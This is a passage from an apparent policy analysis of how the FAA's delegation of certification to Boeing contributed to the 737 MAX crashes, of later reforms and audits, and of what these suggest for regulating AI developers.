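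2. The representatives examine designs and test results and decide whether they comply with the rules.
3. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
4. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly. The FAA can let the company's representatives issue these too.

Congress allowed delegation because the FAA has limited staff and a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than any official could. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate work for the same reasons. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law pressing the FAA to make full use of delegation. The safety record seemed to justify this, since US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

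The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to have its own staff certify new and safety-critical features. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

### The flight-control software

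The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air.

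Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. The discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million, so Boeing staff had a strong reason to make MCAS look unremarkable.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
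|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid a "greater certification and training impact" | An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that he or she told the FAA |
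| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign until after the first crash |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly | The representative told colleagues at Boeing but not the FAA |
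| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert about disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX planes | The FAA learned of this more than 14 months later, after the first crash |

At least four authorised representatives knew about the 2012 simulator test. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds, so an official who saw the result would have had good reason to question the design. But Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. The representatives may have broken no rule by not reporting it, so the rules were at fault as well as the people.

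The committee found failings at the FAA as well as secrecy at Boeing. The agency had asked too few questions, and its own offices had shared information poorly. In two other cases, hiring more experts would not have helped, because FAA managers overruled the technical experts they had and sided with Boeing. One case concerned the MAX's rudder cables and the other concerned lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner.

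### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the system, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance entry. The next day the same plane took off with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died.

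The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive in November, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A delay of a few months may have looked acceptable because the estimated crashes were spread over decades.

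On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the model the next day and the EU the day after. Canada grounded it on 13 March, a few hours before the FAA did. American officials had said they lacked the data to justify a grounding, although their December estimate was far more alarming than anything they had told the public. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

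### Congress and the inspector general

The House committee investigated for 18 months. It held five hearings, obtained about 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and received further evidence from whistleblowers. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the final report, which concluded that Boeing had captured its regulator, meaning the FAA had come to serve the company's interests.

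Two surveys obtained by the committee help explain how this happened. In 2016, 39 per cent of the Boeing representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 49 per cent of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns. These figures cover only people who chose to answer, but they suggest that the failure went beyond a few individuals.

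Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant plane showed that the regulatory system was at fault. The same problem could arise in AI if a regulator mainly checks that developers follow their own safety frameworks, because a developer can fully comply with a framework that is inadequate.

The Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, has an inspector general who audits its agencies. The transport secretary and members of Congress asked for a series of reviews. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General published one of them, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the review found that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had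 led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA accepted all 14 of the review's recommendations.

The committee could expose failures more easily than it could get anyone punished. It had no power to issue fines, and the FAA was slow even to hand over its records. In a letter to the inspector general, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), who led the committee and its aviation subcommittee, complained that the FAA was reluctant to consider civil enforcement against Boeing or the individuals responsible.

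### What the 2020 act changed

The committee's inquiry led to the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with these employees' work. The act also created an expert panel to review manufacturers' safety culture, or how seriously their staff and managers take safety in practice.

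Auditors have measured only some of the results. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined the new rules on interference and the FAA's stricter supervision of Boeing's factories:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Boeing must report alleged pressure on its representatives | It had taken almost six months on average to notify the FAA. After updating its procedures in 2023 it took no more than seven days, but it left out important details |
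| The FAA must review these reports | It had closed 14 of 34 cases, after 335 days on average. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average |
| FAA inspectors audit Boeing and its suppliers | They carried out more than 300 audits in three years, when policy required 54, but production problems continued |
| The FAA issues airworthiness certificates itself | The average number of problems per final 737 inspection rose by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023 |

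Reporting became much faster, but the FAA did not resolve the complaints any faster. The number of audits was also a poor guide to their value. Inspectors chose much of what they examined from their own experience, and they mostly worked weekday day shifts, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times.

The inspection figures are harder to interpret, because inspectors may have become better at finding faults. Even so, they contradict an FAA official's report that quality was steadily improving. In August 2023 officials began the process of letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. They had no written criteria for the decision, and the managers involved did not know that colleagues were still investigating complaints of pressure at Boeing.

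On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, before senior officials had approved the request. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the plane about two months earlier. Workers had opened the panel during repairs, and a photograph taken after the repairs showed retaining bolts missing from three visible places. The FAA temporarily grounded similar planes and limited Boeing's production. The act had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, but this fault arose in the factory.

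Design approval seems to have become stricter. The FAA approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX, only in August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical features. This is the agency's own account of one plane, and no audit has yet shown whether manufacturers now disclose more during design.

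### Returning authority to Boeing

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it restored part of that authority, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 planes (Funk, 2026). The FAA also raised the limit on MAX production in stages from 38 to 47 planes a month.

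Alternating weeks let the FAA compare the company's checks directly with its own, which it could not do in 2023. But Boeing's representatives knew about the comparison and had good reason to be careful while it lasted. The FAA says the change frees its inspectors to look for defects earlier in production, which is sensible if they do so.

The inspector general opened another audit in November 2026 of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Public disclosure remains inconsistent. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for production and safety violations on the 737, but the payment was not disclosed until September, when Ryan (2026) reported it in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*.

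### What carries over to AI

AI regulators depend on companies' knowledge at least as much as the FAA did. The EU AI Office can demand a model's weights and source code, but its staff must know which experiments to ask about. Similarly, the FAA could have demanded Boeing's 2012 simulator result, but only if it had known about the test. Requiring companies to report unfavourable test results without being asked would help more than giving regulators a stronger power to request documents.

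Boeing's representatives had a similar conflict of interest because their pay and careers depended on the company whose designs they approved. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors would face a weaker conflict. A regulator could reduce it further if it assigned assessors by rota, as Ireland's AI Office does with adjudicators, and charged developers for the cost.

AI companies already disclose some problems late, as OpenAI's delay in disclosing the Medicare breach showed. Incident reporting laws should shorten such delays, but most of what Boeing kept from the FAA before the first crash was test results and design decisions. These would not count as incidents under most AI laws and bills proposed so far.

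### Where aviation differs

Aviation has agreed standards for judging test results, and AI testers have few equivalents. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was imperfect, but it gave officials a figure to compare with the 10-second response in Boeing's simulator test.

A grounding order is easy to enforce because planes are physical objects that airlines must keep at airports. AI regulators have no such control over open-weight models.

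The FAA can use decades of flight records and accident reports to estimate how often a plane will fail. AI has no comparable record, which makes a threshold such as 50 deaths much harder to apply. But the MAX case suggests that better estimates would not ensure prompt action, since the FAA had an estimate of 15 crashes and still waited to ground the plane.

National aviation regulators share safety information and often rely on each other's approvals. This system spread the FAA's mistake around the world, but it also meant other governments had the expertise and legal power to ground the plane before the FAA did. Few governments could do the same with an American AI model.

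People who write about AI policy already draw comparisons with nuclear facilities, Victorian factories and electricity. The James Madison Institute objects to a central checkpoint for AI models on the grounds that politicians would misuse it. The FAA's record points to the opposite danger, that a checkpoint becomes too lenient towards a company it depends on.

### The test scenario

The FAA has no power over AI models, but the scenario can be applied to an aircraft. Suppose that 20 days before the first delivery, FAA testers found that one failed sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down, and the manufacturer disputed the finding.

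Airlines could not fly the plane until the FAA approved its design, so the agency would not need a stop order. It could demand more tests and let the delivery date pass. The manufacturer could ask a federal appeals court to review a final refusal, but the plane would remain on the ground in the meantime.

If airlines were already flying the aircraft model, the FAA could order them to fix or ground it, and its directive to them would describe the danger. None of the AI bodies has a clear duty to give companies at risk such a warning.
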